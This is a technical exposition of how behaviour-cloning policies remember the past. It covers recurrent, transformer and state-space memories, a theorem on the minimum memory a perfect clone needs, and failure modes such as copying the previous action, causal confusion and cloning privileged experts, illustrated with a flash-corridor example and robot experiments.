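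Training can still fail when the delay is long. Li and colleagues trained clones on two standard memory tests, in which an early cue determines a much later action. The clone learned to carry the necessary information in 87 of 192 runs. When it had to carry two or three bits for 100 steps, it failed in all 32 runs. These clones store a discrete code, which is harder to train than a GRU's continuous vector, so the failure rates may not apply to GRUs.

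### Windows, transformers and state-space models

Recurrence is only one way to give a clone access to the past. According to *DSSP* (2026), most robot policies act on the current observation or a short *window* of recent ones. A window needs no learned update, but the policy cannot use anything older than the window. Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, give an example in which an operator lifts a bar with a hidden off-centre weight, sees it tilt, puts it down and grasps it again nearer the weight. The longest window they test covers about 1.5 seconds of a 17-second run, so the tilt can be outside it by the second grasp. Longer windows can also make a clone worse, because they give it more accidental patterns to learn.

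A *transformer* keeps an entry for every past step. Each entry has a key $k_i$, which serves for matching, and a value $v_i$, which holds content. At step $t$ the network computes a query $q_t$, compares it with all the keys, and averages the values according to how well they match:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}, \qquad c_t = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i.$$

At the junction, a query that matches the three flashes equally gives each a weight of 1/3. If left has the value +1 and right has −1, the result for left, left, right is 1/3, and its sign gives the turn. The entries for the flashes are still there, so no information has to survive 50 updates. However, each new step has more entries to search, so the total work grows with the square of the run's length. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this growth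 as one reason transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

*State-space models* return to a fixed-size state, with a simpler update. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MTIL*, write it for Mamba-2, a widely used model of this kind, as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

The hand-made counter is the smallest example, with $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all equal to 1. In Mamba these quantities depend on the current input, so the model can keep its state in a blank corridor and change it when a flash appears, much as a GRU does. Unlike a GRU's gates, they do not depend on the previous state, and no tanh comes between one state and the next. Two consecutive updates therefore combine into a single update of the same form, so training can process the steps of a demonstration in parallel.

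This simplicity limits what these models can do. Lizaire and colleagues report a proof that models with nonlinear functions between layers but not between time steps cannot solve certain problems of tracking a changing state, though these do not include adding up flashes.

| Memory | What it carries | Work per step in a longer run | What is left of an observation from 50 steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|
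| Window of $k$ observations | the last $k$ observations | constant | nothing, unless $k$ is more than 50 |
| GRU or LSTM | a state of fixed size | constant | its effect on the state |
| State-space model | a state of fixed size in each layer | constant | its effect on the state |
| Transformer | an entry for every step | grows | its own entry |

GRUs, LSTMs and state-space models all compress the past into a state that mixes the second flash with everything else, so finding out what happened to the flash means recovering it from that mixture. In a transformer, one can look up the flash's entry and its weight in the average at the junction. This is easier to inspect but doesn't fully explain the policy's decision, because an entry in the deeper layers may already contain information from other steps, and the weight doesn't show what later layers did with the result.

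With Mamba, it also matters whether one inspects the output or the state carried forward, because the state can contain information that the current output leaves out. In *Action-Effect Memory Pretraining for Robot Manipulation* (2026), for example, the policy receives only Mamba's output for the latest image as its summary of the history, while the state stays internal to Mamba.

### Recurrent clones on robots

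*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) made recurrent cloning a standard baseline in robotics. The study, usually called robomimic after its software, compared plain behaviour cloning (BC) with BC-RNN, which uses a two-layer LSTM. People demonstrated the tasks by steering simulated arms with a smartphone. In the Square task, the robot fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms move a hammer from a closed container to a bin, passing it from one arm to the other. In Tool Hang, an arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it.

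| Task | Demonstrators | Input | BC | BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | skilled | object positions | 79% | 84% |
| Square | mixed | object positions | 53% | 78% |
| Transport | skilled | object positions | 17% | 71% |
| Tool Hang | skilled | object positions | 29% | 19% |
| Tool Hang | skilled | camera images | 20% | 67% |

These figures come from the training checkpoint of each policy that performed best in rollouts. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations instead reduced success by at least 10%, and in the worst case to zero.

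BC-RNN achieves these gains with very little memory. It trains on ten-step sequences and resets its hidden state every ten steps during a rollout. At 20 actions a second, ten steps last half a second, while the Transport task takes about 23 seconds. Using sequences of 30 or 50 steps brought no significant improvement. The LSTM therefore contributed mostly short-term information, perhaps the direction of a movement under way. In a corridor task with ten blank steps, this version of BC-RNN would do no better than the memoryless clone, because the flashes come at steps 1 to 3 and the hidden state is reset after step 10, before the junction at step 14.

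BC-RNN is still in use. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) applies it to robots in chemistry laboratories and describes the hidden state as a compressed representation of the history. Newer policies keep that state for the whole run. In a simulated task where two arms fit parts together, Zhou and colleagues' Mamba-2 policy, MTIL, succeeded 84% of the time with its full history, compared with 56% when they reset the same design every ten steps. In a 'real-world' task, a robot had to insert a tube into one holder and then another. MTIL completed it in 54% of attempts. ACT, a transformer policy that acts on the present view, often skipped the first holder and never succeeded.

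Vanjani, Hatab and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAT*, tested policies on a real robot arm with three tasks that each needed a different kind of memory. The arm had to put exactly two scoops of soil in a pot, wait about 30 seconds before adding a pepper to another pot, or return a sponge to an unmarked starting place. Their best policy averaged 67% success, compared with 8% for the best policy with a short history, which kept scooping after the second scoop in 17 of 20 attempts.

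Vanjani and colleagues also compared ways of updating the state. Two rules that add new evidence to old, as the counter does, gave success rates of 85% and 90% on the scooping task. A rule that overwrites what the state holds about a similar event gave 20%. The overwriting policy still made exactly two scoops in 14 of its 20 attempts, and most of its failures came later, so its low score is not good evidence that overwriting loses the count. Each policy had only one training run. The memory also includes an attention layer with an entry for every step, so the successes can't be attributed to the compressed state alone.

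In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026), policies that compress the history into a state did much worse than the paper's own policy, HALO, which stores the whole history and retrieves a few relevant entries at each step. A simulated robot had to fetch an object it had seen earlier, or put a bowl back on the plate it came from. HALO succeeded in 64% of attempts at the first task and 32% at the second, compared with 14% and 12% for an LSTM and 20% and 18% for Mamba. Part of HALO's advantage came from extra training on questions about earlier events, without which it scored 42% and 29%. A standard transformer, which also stores the whole history, reached only 26% and 23%, so storing everything was not enough by itself.

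A network with a memory may also fail to use it. Habekost, Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *SmoLSTM*, point out that plain cloning rewards quick reactions to the current image, which are usually enough for a low loss. They therefore blank out the entire observation on 15% of training steps, so that the policy has to choose its action from the hidden state alone. Their network is an LSTM variant with matrix cells, and they never reset its state during a normal run. It succeeded 77.5% of the time on ten simulated tasks that require memory, but the same trained network succeeded 7% of the time when they reset its state at every step of the rollout.

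## What the hidden state has to contain

A clone's success rate indicates whether it remembered enough, but not what it remembered. Before looking inside a network, we can ask what a perfect clone of any architecture would have to remember. It might need the belief, a prediction of future observations, or only the differences between histories that will change what the expert does. These three possibilities require different amounts of memory in the corridor task.

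The usual measure of an amount of memory is *entropy*. If a memory takes value $i$ with probability $p_i$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. $H(X \mid O)$ is the average entropy that remains in $X$ when we know $O$.

After the third flash, the belief has four possible values that are almost equally likely, so its entropy is almost 2 bits. The expert turns left or right equally often, so its choice of turn has an entropy of only 1 bit. A clone could therefore match every turn by carrying a single on-off unit down the corridor, but that unit would not be enough to recover the belief. Whether or not all three flashes agreed, the best estimate from the unit would give a probability of 0.896 to the side it indicates.

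### The belief

Hauskrecht, in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), defines a *sufficient information state* as a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to optimal control and whose new value depends only on its previous value, the last action and the new observation. The belief meets this definition, a result that goes back to Åström in 1965. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) explains that this is because two histories with the same belief have the same probabilities of all future states, observations and costs under any sequence of actions.

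The belief is enough for acting optimally, but an optimal policy doesn't have to store it. In the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues' plan is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than the other. They turn this plan into a graph in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to another node. Five nodes are enough, one for each difference from −2 to 2. An agent can follow the graph by remembering only the current node, without calculating probabilities. In general, one node can stand for a range of beliefs.

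The belief can also contain too little information for cloning, because it is sufficient for maximising reward but the expert may do something else. Suppose the corridor expert always turned to the side of the last flash. The sequences left-left-right and left-right-left both give a belief of 0.8 in left, but this expert would turn right after the first and left after the second. A clone that stored only the belief could not tell the two sequences apart.

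### Predictions of future observations

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed describing a situation by what one would observe after various actions. A *test* $q$ is a sequence of future actions and observations, such as "walk forward and see a left flash". Its probability is the chance of those observations if one takes those actions. A *predictive state* is a list of such probabilities, long enough to determine the probability of every other test. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, write the link to the belief as

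$$p(q \mid \eta_t) = \sum_s b_t(s)\, u_q(s),$$

where $u_q(s)$ is the test's probability when starting from state $s$. Anyone who has the belief can therefore calculate every prediction. Littman and colleagues proved that the list never has to be longer than the number of states in the smallest POMDP that describes the same system.

Predictive states are attractive for interpretation because their values have a meaning by definition. *Recurrent Predictive State Policy Networks* (2018) contrasts them with ordinary hidden states because a predictive state encodes the distribution of future observations given future actions, and so refers only to observable quantities. *Predictive-State Decoders* (2017) adds a loss that trains an ordinary recurrent network's hidden state to predict statistics of the next few observations, which brings it closer to a predictive state.

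In the corridor, though, a predictive state does not retain the information about the flashes that the clone needs. After the third flash, every walker will see the same blank steps and then the junction, so all eight sequences lead to the same predictions. The table compares what each kind of memory has to distinguish as the flashes arrive.

| After | Belief | Prediction of observations | What changes the expert's turn |
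|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flash | 2 values (1 bit) | 2 values (1 bit) | 2 values (1 bit) |
| 2 flashes | 3 values (1.58 bits) | 3 values (1.58 bits) | 3 values (1.58 bits) |
| 3 flashes | 4 values (2 bits) | 1 value (0 bits) | 2 values (1 bit) |

If the first two flashes point the same way, they determine the expert's eventual turn; otherwise the third flash does. After two flashes, even the smallest memory therefore needs three values, one for each possible turn and one for undecided.

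The middle column changes if the prize also counts as an observation. "Turn left and find the prize" is then a test whose probability equals the belief in left, so the predictive state again has four values. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) describes a published algorithm that adds rewards to the observations in this way, because the original predictive states could not always represent future rewards.

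Training a memory to predict observations can also make it store information that the policy doesn't need. Li and colleagues built a grid corridor in which a hidden drift pushed the walker sideways but never affected the expert's choices. With five possible drifts, a memory trained to predict both observations and actions carried 0.85 bits about the drift, compared with 0.01 bits for one trained to predict only the expert's actions.

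### Distinctions that change the expert's actions

Li and colleagues look for the least memory a clone needs to reproduce a given expert. They begin with the current action, and group two environment states if both produce the same observation and the expert has the same action probabilities in both. This grouping is the *behavioural quotient*. If $G_t$ is the group that contains the current state, a clone needs $H(G_t \mid o_t)$ bits of memory to choose the current action correctly. For example, if 512 equally likely states produce the same observation and lead the expert to only four different actions, each equally often, the clone needs 2 bits instead of the 9 required to identify the state.

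In the blank corridor the expert always walks forward, so all states that look alike belong to one group and the current action needs no memory. A clone that kept nothing there would fail at the junction. Li and colleagues therefore also compare histories by what can happen later, working backwards from the last step. Two histories are *compatible* at the last step if they end in the same observation and the expert acts in the same way after both. At earlier steps they must also remain compatible after every continuation that can follow both of them:

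$$\eta \sim_t \eta' \iff (o_t, G_t) \text{ is the same for both, and } \eta u \sim_{t+1} \eta' u \text{ for every } u \in U_t(\eta) \cap U_t(\eta').$$

Here $u$ is one action together with the next observation, and $U_t(\eta)$ contains every such pair that can follow $\eta$ when the expert acts.

At the junction, two histories are compatible if the same side had the majority of flashes. Every blank step has only one continuation, so the same two groups apply all the way back to the start of the corridor. After two flashes, the histories left-left and right-left end in the same observation, and the expert walks forward after both. But a right flash could follow either, and the expert would then turn left at the junction in the first case and right in the second. The two histories are therefore incompatible, and a perfect clone must distinguish them.

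The definition considers only shared continuations because the clone will also see future observations. Suppose a screen at the junction showed which side had the majority of flashes. A left-majority history and a right-majority history ending just before the junction would then have no shared continuation, because their next observations would differ. They would count as compatible, so the clone would not have to remember anything about the flashes.

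### The minimum and its proof

The main theorem applies when compatibility is *transitive*: whenever one history is compatible with a second and the second with a third, the first is compatible with the third. Histories then fall into separate classes. If $\Gamma_t$ is the class of the current history, the least memory that a perfect recurrent clone can have is

$$R_t = H(\Gamma_t \mid o_t) \;\ge\; H(G_t \mid o_t).$$

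The theorem covers clones with a discrete memory, a deterministic update and no other way of carrying information forward.

The proof first shows that no perfect clone can use less memory. If two histories end in the same observation and leave the clone with the same memory, the clone gives them the same action probabilities, so the expert must too. If the same action and observation then follow both histories, the clone's updated memory is also the same, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Repeating this through the last step shows that the two histories are compatible. A perfect clone can therefore give the same memory only to histories from the same class.

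The classes themselves can serve as the memory. Compatible histories stay compatible after a shared continuation, so the old class, the action and the new observation determine the new class. This gives an update rule that attains the minimum at every step.

Compatibility can fail to be transitive because histories with no shared future automatically count as compatible. Li and colleagues give an example with three equally likely histories. The first and third can both continue with $u$, but the expert then acts differently after each. The second can continue only with $w$, which never follows the others, so it is compatible with both. Merging all compatible pairs would put the first and third together and cause a mistake. A perfect clone can merge the second history with the first or the third, but not both, so it needs at least 0.918 bits of memory, compared with 1.585 for keeping all three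 apart. Both merges reach this minimum, so knowing that a clone uses the least possible memory does not determine which grouping it stores.

A clone's hidden state may have to hold information that the current action doesn't need. In one simulated robot task, an arm sees an early cue that indicates which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in. The arm waits, grasps the object, waits again and places it. During the first wait, the current action needs no memory, but the clone must remember both instructions, which takes 2 bits. After the grasp it must remember only the slot, which takes 1 bit, and after the placement it needs no memory.

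A clone that makes mistakes can store less information in its hidden state. If two choices are equally likely and the clone's error rate is $D$, the hidden state must hold at least $1 - H_2(D)$ bits at the moment of choice, where $H_2(D)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $D$. A corridor clone that turns the wrong way 4% of the time could in principle carry only 0.76 bits to the junction.

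### A policy with a countable memory

The continuous state of a GRU can take so many values that its entropy is hard to compare with a minimum of 1 or 2 bits. Li and colleagues therefore trained a policy that passes only one of 16 learned codes from step to step. At each step, a network computes a vector from the old code, the last action and the new observation, and the nearest of the 16 code vectors becomes the new code. The policy chooses its action from the new code and the current observation. In most runs, the training loss also included a small penalty on the information in the code.

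A code that retains no information also has low entropy, so the study first checks whether the code holds what the task requires. A run is *sufficient* if the code and the observation together account for more than 90% of the required information at the relevant steps. Each setting had eight runs from different random starts.

In one task, the arm handled an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses. An early probe revealed the mass, which affected how the arm moved but never which action the expert chose, so the requirement while grasping was 0 bits. All eight runs were sufficient for every number of masses. Their codes carried between 0 and 0.10 bits, and 91% to 99% of rollouts succeeded. Even without the penalty, the codes carried only 0.18 bits with 128 masses and 0.10 with 512, so imitation alone did little to make the clone retain the mass.

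When Li and colleagues also trained the code to identify the mass and gave it a larger codebook, it carried 2.25 bits for four masses and 8.71 bits for 512, but these clones succeeded much less often. Storing the mass in a separate code raised the success rate to 90–97%, so the extra information did not by itself cause the failures.

In a second task, a display briefly showed a number from a range of 32, 128 or 512 values. The expert chose the grasp by which quarter of the range the number was in, and the slot by which half. The hidden state therefore had to contain 2 bits before the grasp, whatever the size of the range. The codes were sufficient in 23 of 24 runs and carried 2.00 to 2.03 bits on average.

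These results fit the theorem closely, but they come from tasks with small requirements that can be computed exactly. In a harder variant of the two-instruction task with many hidden situations, the average rate rose and fewer runs were sufficient as the number of situations grew.

### Why training can miss the minimum

The theorem guarantees that a small memory exists, but training may not find it. On the two-instruction task, the best unassisted variants were sufficient in only 6 of 40 runs across five settings. Li and colleagues then added *future-behaviour supervision*, in which an extra output was trained to predict, from the code and the current observation, what the expert would do at a randomly chosen later step. The targets came from a separate transformer that received the whole history up to that point. They phased out the extra loss before training ended, and the finished policy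 used neither the transformer nor the extra output.

With this supervision, 36 of 40 runs were sufficient. For policies using camera images with the longest wait, the number of sufficient runs rose from zero to six out of eight, and rollout success rose from 8% to 57%. The supervision directly trains the network to store an instruction long before it affects an action, whereas the ordinary imitation loss does so only through a long chain of updates.

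It did not solve the problem of long delays. Li and colleagues also trained clones on the T-maze with one reliable sign, and the table shows how many of eight runs solved the maze.

| Policy | 50-step corridor | 100-step corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 16 codes, plain imitation | 0 | 0 |
| 16 codes, future-behaviour supervision | 5 | 0 |
| GRU with 128 units | 8 | 7 |

GRUs with four or eight units failed in every run, even with a 20-step corridor. They also had smaller input and output layers, so state size may not be the only reason. Spare codes helped in a task that needed exactly eight distinct memories. With eight codes, none of 24 runs produced a sufficient memory, compared with 15 runs with 16 codes and 23 runs with 24 codes. To train reliably, a memory may therefore need more room than the task requires, which leaves space for information that the expert's actions do not depend on.

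### What the measurement can miss

A clone with low measured entropy can still remember a lot. In another version of the policy, Li and colleagues kept a GRU state alongside the codes but measured only the codes. They found 1.06 bits on the two-instruction task, where a perfect clone needs 2, although the policy succeeded in nearly every rollout. The unmeasured GRU state carried the rest. Anyone who records only part of what a recurrent policy passes forward can underestimate its memory in the same way.

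The arm's pose or an object's position can also carry information outside the network. As one clone prepared to use one of two slots, its arm gradually drifted towards a different position for each, until the two positions were about 2 cm apart. It could then infer from its own pose which slot to use. In an early version of a task where the arm weighed objects, it set them down in slightly different positions depending on their mass. A probe trained on later observations identified the object's mass class, out of four, 88.5% of the time. The researchers therefore had to return the object to a fixed position before they could test the clone's memory.

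### What an interpreter can expect to find

If a clone reproduces its expert perfectly, someone with access to everything it carries forward can recover the required distinctions. In the corridor, the required distinction is the majority side. The theorem does not limit how complicated the recovery is or what else the state contains.

Li and colleagues found such extra information even in their small codes. During the second wait of the two-instruction task, where 1 bit is enough, sufficient codes from plain training carried 1.38 bits with the penalty and 1.53 without it. Sufficient codes trained with future-behaviour supervision that did not fade out carried 2.14 bits. Part of this surplus recorded where the object had originally been, because that affected the size of the arm's later movements. When the researchers trained new clones on objects that always started in the same place, the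 surplus fell from 1.16 bits to 0.23. Almost none of the surplus concerned the grasp side, which a person would be most likely to look for. An ordinary GRU has far more room to store extra information and no penalty for storing it.

The required distinctions may also not match the ones a person cares about. In the clinic example, the doctor skips the scan both for a patient who is surely well and for one who is surely ill. If both files end in the same score, and the doctor would respond the same way to every later score either patient could get, the two histories are compatible. A perfect clone can then store them as one case, even though an auditor would want to see the difference. If the doctor would respond differently to some later score, the clone must keep the patients apart, but only because their future treatment differs, and it still doesn't have to label one as well and the other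 as ill.

Policies that must handle many goals have to remember more. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must do well in several environments without knowing which one it is in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, the agent's memory must differ between them. If the values of enough additional goals can also be estimated from the memory, one can decode from it approximately how actions change the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves a related result for agents that pursue many goals, but notes that optimal behaviour need not reveal the transition probabilities when every state looks the same.

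In the corridor, adding goals can increase what the hidden state has to contain. Suppose a sign at the junction sometimes offers the walker a sure payment, worth either 70% or 90% of the prize, instead of a turn. A walker whose belief in one side is 0.8 should refuse the smaller payment and accept the larger one, while a walker at 0.985 should refuse both. To respond well to every offer, a policy has to keep all four belief values distinct. A clone of the original expert doesn't need to, because that expert always turns to the majority side.

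Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that the history determines the expert's behaviour. They also studied a small task without this assumption, in which the clone missed the cue in 30% of runs but the expert still knew it. The best prediction from the history then treats "cue missed" as a third case alongside the two possible cues, which raised the memory requirement from 1 bit to 1.58 bits at one step and from 2 to 2.58 at the next. The trained clones learned to remember that they had missed the cue, even though the expert's decisions don't depend on this. They still could not reproduce what the expert did in those runs.

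## What cloning from histories learns by mistake

A clone must store certain distinctions in its memory to reproduce its expert perfectly. Training often produces an imperfect clone, which predicts the expert's recorded actions well by using the history in a way that fails once the clone acts by itself.

### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then drives. Suppose a demonstration has 100 steps and the light changes halfway through. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is right on 98 of the 99 steps after the first. If it gives repetition a probability of 98/99, its log loss over those steps is 5.6, compared with 68.6 for guessing evenly between the two actions. Copying achieves 92% of the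 possible improvement over guessing without using the traffic light.

During a rollout, the previous action is the clone's own. The car starts at rest with the brake on, so a clone that picks the more probable action keeps braking and never drives off.

Training could remove the remaining 5.6 by making the clone respond to the light. But the light matters at only one step per demonstration and takes up only a few pixels, while the previous action is easy to get. The recurrent update given earlier takes $a_{t-1}$ as an input, and a policy that sees only images can infer it from the difference between the last two images. Wen and colleagues expect this *copycat problem*, in which the clone repeats the previous action, wherever the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the earlier ones can be recovered from the history.

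The copycat has an error rate of only 1% on the expert's data, but it makes the mistake in every run. The guarantee for log loss does not rule this out, because the copycat's loss is still 5.6 per run above the lowest possible value.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated control tasks, most of them with walking or running figures. They hid the velocities and trained clones on the two latest observations. They then trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the experts' in all six tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged figure, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some clones of a running figure never started to move.

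The clone's internal features also contained the previous action. On Hopper, a network that received those features and the current action recovered the previous action with an error of 0.0004, compared with 0.005 from the current action alone. This doesn't prove that the clone was copying, since the previous action can be useful for other reasons. Wen and colleagues therefore trained an adversary network to recover the previous action from the features, and trained the clone to make the adversary fail. The adversary also received the expert's current action, so the training didn't push the clone to remove information that the two actions share.

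This raised the Hopper clone's reward from 293 to 683, although its error in predicting the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations became ten times larger. Adding a penalty on the information in the features raised the reward to 1,086. Choosing the clone with the lowest held-out error would therefore have selected the one with the lowest reward. The expert, which had the velocities, earned 1,780.

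A recurrent network's limited state did not help in these experiments, though it might be expected to discourage this kind of excess information. The recurrent clone scored lower than the ordinary one in four of the six tasks and about the same in the other two.

### Causes and correlates

Copying is a case of a broader problem that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) had described a year earlier in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which works well on the expert's data. But the light is an effect of braking, so a clone that waits for it will not brake for a pedestrian.

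*Causal confusion* occurs when a clone relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions in the demonstrations but does not cause them. The two are correlated because the expert's earlier actions influence what the expert sees next. In a rollout, the earlier actions come from the clone, so the correlation can disappear. Switching on the dashboard's brake light by hand and watching whether the expert brakes could expose the mistake, but a fixed set of demonstrations contains no such test.

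De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and others compared the same network with and without the car's recent path as input, in a realistic driving game. With the path, the network predicted held-out demonstrations better (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as it did without the path.

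To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that can act with any subset of its inputs switched off. To find which inputs the policy should use, they then either tried different subsets in the environment or asked the expert about states where the subsets led to different actions. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid needing the expert's answers or a reward by choosing the states from which runs start.

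De Haan and colleagues' method works best when each input is either a cause of the expert's action or only correlated with it. When they applied a random rotation to the inputs of a simple driving task, so that each input combined causes and correlates, the method performed worse. The units of a recurrent hidden state can also combine the two, so switching off one unit at a time may not separate a shortcut from the information the clone needs.

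### A probe that works only on expert runs

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how a clone's record of past events changes when the clone starts to act. Their policies are transformers that receive a few earlier camera frames, so they have no recurrent hidden state, but like recurrent policies they are trained on histories. In one simulated task, a robot enters the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change in every run. After a 1, the next digit could be 1, 2 or 3, so the robot needs to know how many digits it has entered. In another task, the robot drops two lemons into a bowl, where they become invisible, and then presses a button.

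A probe was trained on the policy's features to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed. It did well on expert runs it had not seen. On rollouts of a policy that predicted 10 actions at a time, its error was 7.2 times as large as on those expert runs, and its accuracy was close to chance. For a policy that predicted 50 actions at a time, the error was 2.9 times as large.

A likely reason is that repeating a recent movement predicts the next few actions well but not the later ones, so predicting a longer chunk requires the policy to infer where it is in the task. Longer chunks greatly improved the success of policies with a history, but hardly affected a policy that received the number of presses as an input. A policy trained to predict 50 actions kept much of its advantage even when it carried out only 10 before predicting again, so the benefit came largely from what the policy had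 to learn, not just from committing to long sequences of movements.

If the policy's features represent progress badly, one could try training them on progress directly. Mark and colleagues added a loss that trained the image encoder to output the correct number of presses. This improved its accuracy on unseen expert runs. On rollouts, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, where guessing among the seven possible counts would give 14%. The share of digits the robot entered correctly fell from 56% to 19%. A policy that presses wrong buttons also creates more unusual histories, so part of the fall in accuracy may be both a cause and a result of the poor performance.

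The extra loss can also reward shortcuts. In expert runs, elapsed time or the arm's path might indicate the number of presses quite accurately, but neither does after the arm misses a button and tries again. But extra training for memory can help, as it did when Li and colleagues trained their clones to predict the expert's future behaviour.

### Too few kinds of history

Mark and colleagues attribute these failures to poor *coverage*. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, while a robot dataset contains a few hundred demonstrations, mostly of competent behaviour. A clone that makes a mistake soon has a history unlike any in the dataset. In a real task of putting marshmallows into a bowl, a clone given past frames sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

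Their remedy is to give the policy only the current images and a few *keyframes* from the history, taken at moments such as the opening of a drawer. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks once a second whether such an event has just happened. Two runs with the same events but different fumbles then give the policy similar inputs.

The table compares this method with three other policies on a real two-armed robot. The first sees only the present, the second receives past frames sampled at regular intervals, and the third receives those same frames but is also trained to predict its own past actions.

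| Task | Present only | Regular past frames | Past frames and past-action prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in six drawers | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle (partial credit) | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Predicting past actions helps when those actions show how far the task has progressed, but not in the drawer search, where the robot pulls back in the same way after finding a drawer empty and after failing to grasp the key.

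More demonstrations also helped. On the mug task, the policy with regular frames first got worse as Mark and colleagues added data, but it eventually matched the keyframe policy, which fits their diagnosis. Keyframes also have drawbacks. Someone has to decide in advance which events matter in each task, and the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to respond, which is sometimes too slow for the mug task. The model also makes mistakes, such as counting a handful of marshmallows when the robot's hand was empty, which makes the robot stop too early. Supplying the correct keyframe on the mug task raised success only from 60% to 70%, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

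Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, are less optimistic about adding data. They trained policies on a small navigation task in which the agent must reach −1 or +1 at step $L$ and is shown the correct target only once, at a random earlier step. Policies given the full history succeeded less often as $L$ grew, and their success rate seemed to level off as the number of demonstrations increased.

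They also sorted failures on three simulated robot tasks into failures of memory and failures of movement. In one task, the robot lifts a bar, sees it tilt, and must choose a better grip for its second attempt. When policies with past frames failed at this task, they had always chosen the right grip but carried it out badly. When the task was to count five cubes into a bowl, every failure was one of memory. A clone with a low success rate therefore hasn't necessarily forgotten something, because the additional frames can also make it worse at using the present view.

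Dashora and colleagues' own policy receives a compressed summary of the history. A vision-language model first marks the parts of the training images that are worth remembering, and an encoder learns to compress them into one vector per step, from which a decoder can reconstruct them. The encoder is then frozen, and the policy learns to act from the latest few vectors. Across four tasks, this policy succeeded 91.5% of the time, compared with 66.8% for a keyframe policy. It did not need the vision-language model during rollouts.

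Their explanation is that even the timing of keyframes can become a shortcut. A policy trained and tested with perfectly timed keyframes improved when they shifted the training keyframes by moderate random amounts. The encoder attends to a stretch of time around each event, so its vectors change more smoothly.

### When the expert knows more than the clone

So far, the history has contained what the clone needed, but a *privileged expert* acts on information the clone never receives. Suppose the corridor expert knew where the prize was and always turned towards it. After two left flashes and one right flash, the prize is on the left in 80% of cases, so the expert turns left in 80% of the demonstrations with that history. The clone with the lowest log loss gives "left" a probability of 0.8.

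If the clone acts by sampling from its own probabilities, it finds the prize with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

For this flash sequence, always choosing the likelier side would succeed 80% of the time. Over all flash sequences, sampling a side from the learned probabilities succeeds 83% of the time and always choosing the likelier side succeeds 89.6% of the time, while the expert never fails. More demonstrations cannot bring the log loss below 0.28 per run.

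Cloning the privileged expert also changes what the hidden state has to contain. The clone of the original expert needed only the majority side, but the clone of the privileged expert must give a left turn different probabilities after two left flashes and after three, so it has to keep all four belief values distinct. In the one-unit counter described earlier, training would move the readout weight towards $\ln 4$, where the output equals the belief. An interpreter is therefore more likely to find the belief in the clone of the privileged expert, even though that expert did not need the belief to act.

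Choosing the more likely action does not always fix the policy. In the tiger problem, an expert who knows where the tiger is opens the other door immediately. The expert never listens in its demonstrations, so the clone doesn't learn to listen and opens a door at random.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Suppose the corridor splits into two lanes after the third flash. The walker picks a lane, sees two more flashes, and can still turn either way at the junction. The privileged expert always picks the lane on the prize's side. The lane therefore predicts the final turn perfectly in the demonstrations, so the clone with the lowest log loss turns towards its own lane's side regardless of the last two flashes.

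When the clone walks, it can only pick its lane from the flashes. Say that it sees two left flashes and one right, picks the left lane, and then sees two right flashes. The odds on left are now $4^{2-3}$, or 1 to 4, so

$$P(\text{expert turns left} \mid \text{flashes, expert in left lane}) = 1,$$
$$P(\text{prize on left} \mid \text{flashes, clone in left lane}) = 0.2.$$

The clone treats its own guess as if it were the expert's knowledge, so it uses the first probability where the second applies. As a result, it turns left with probability 1 and fails four times out of five.

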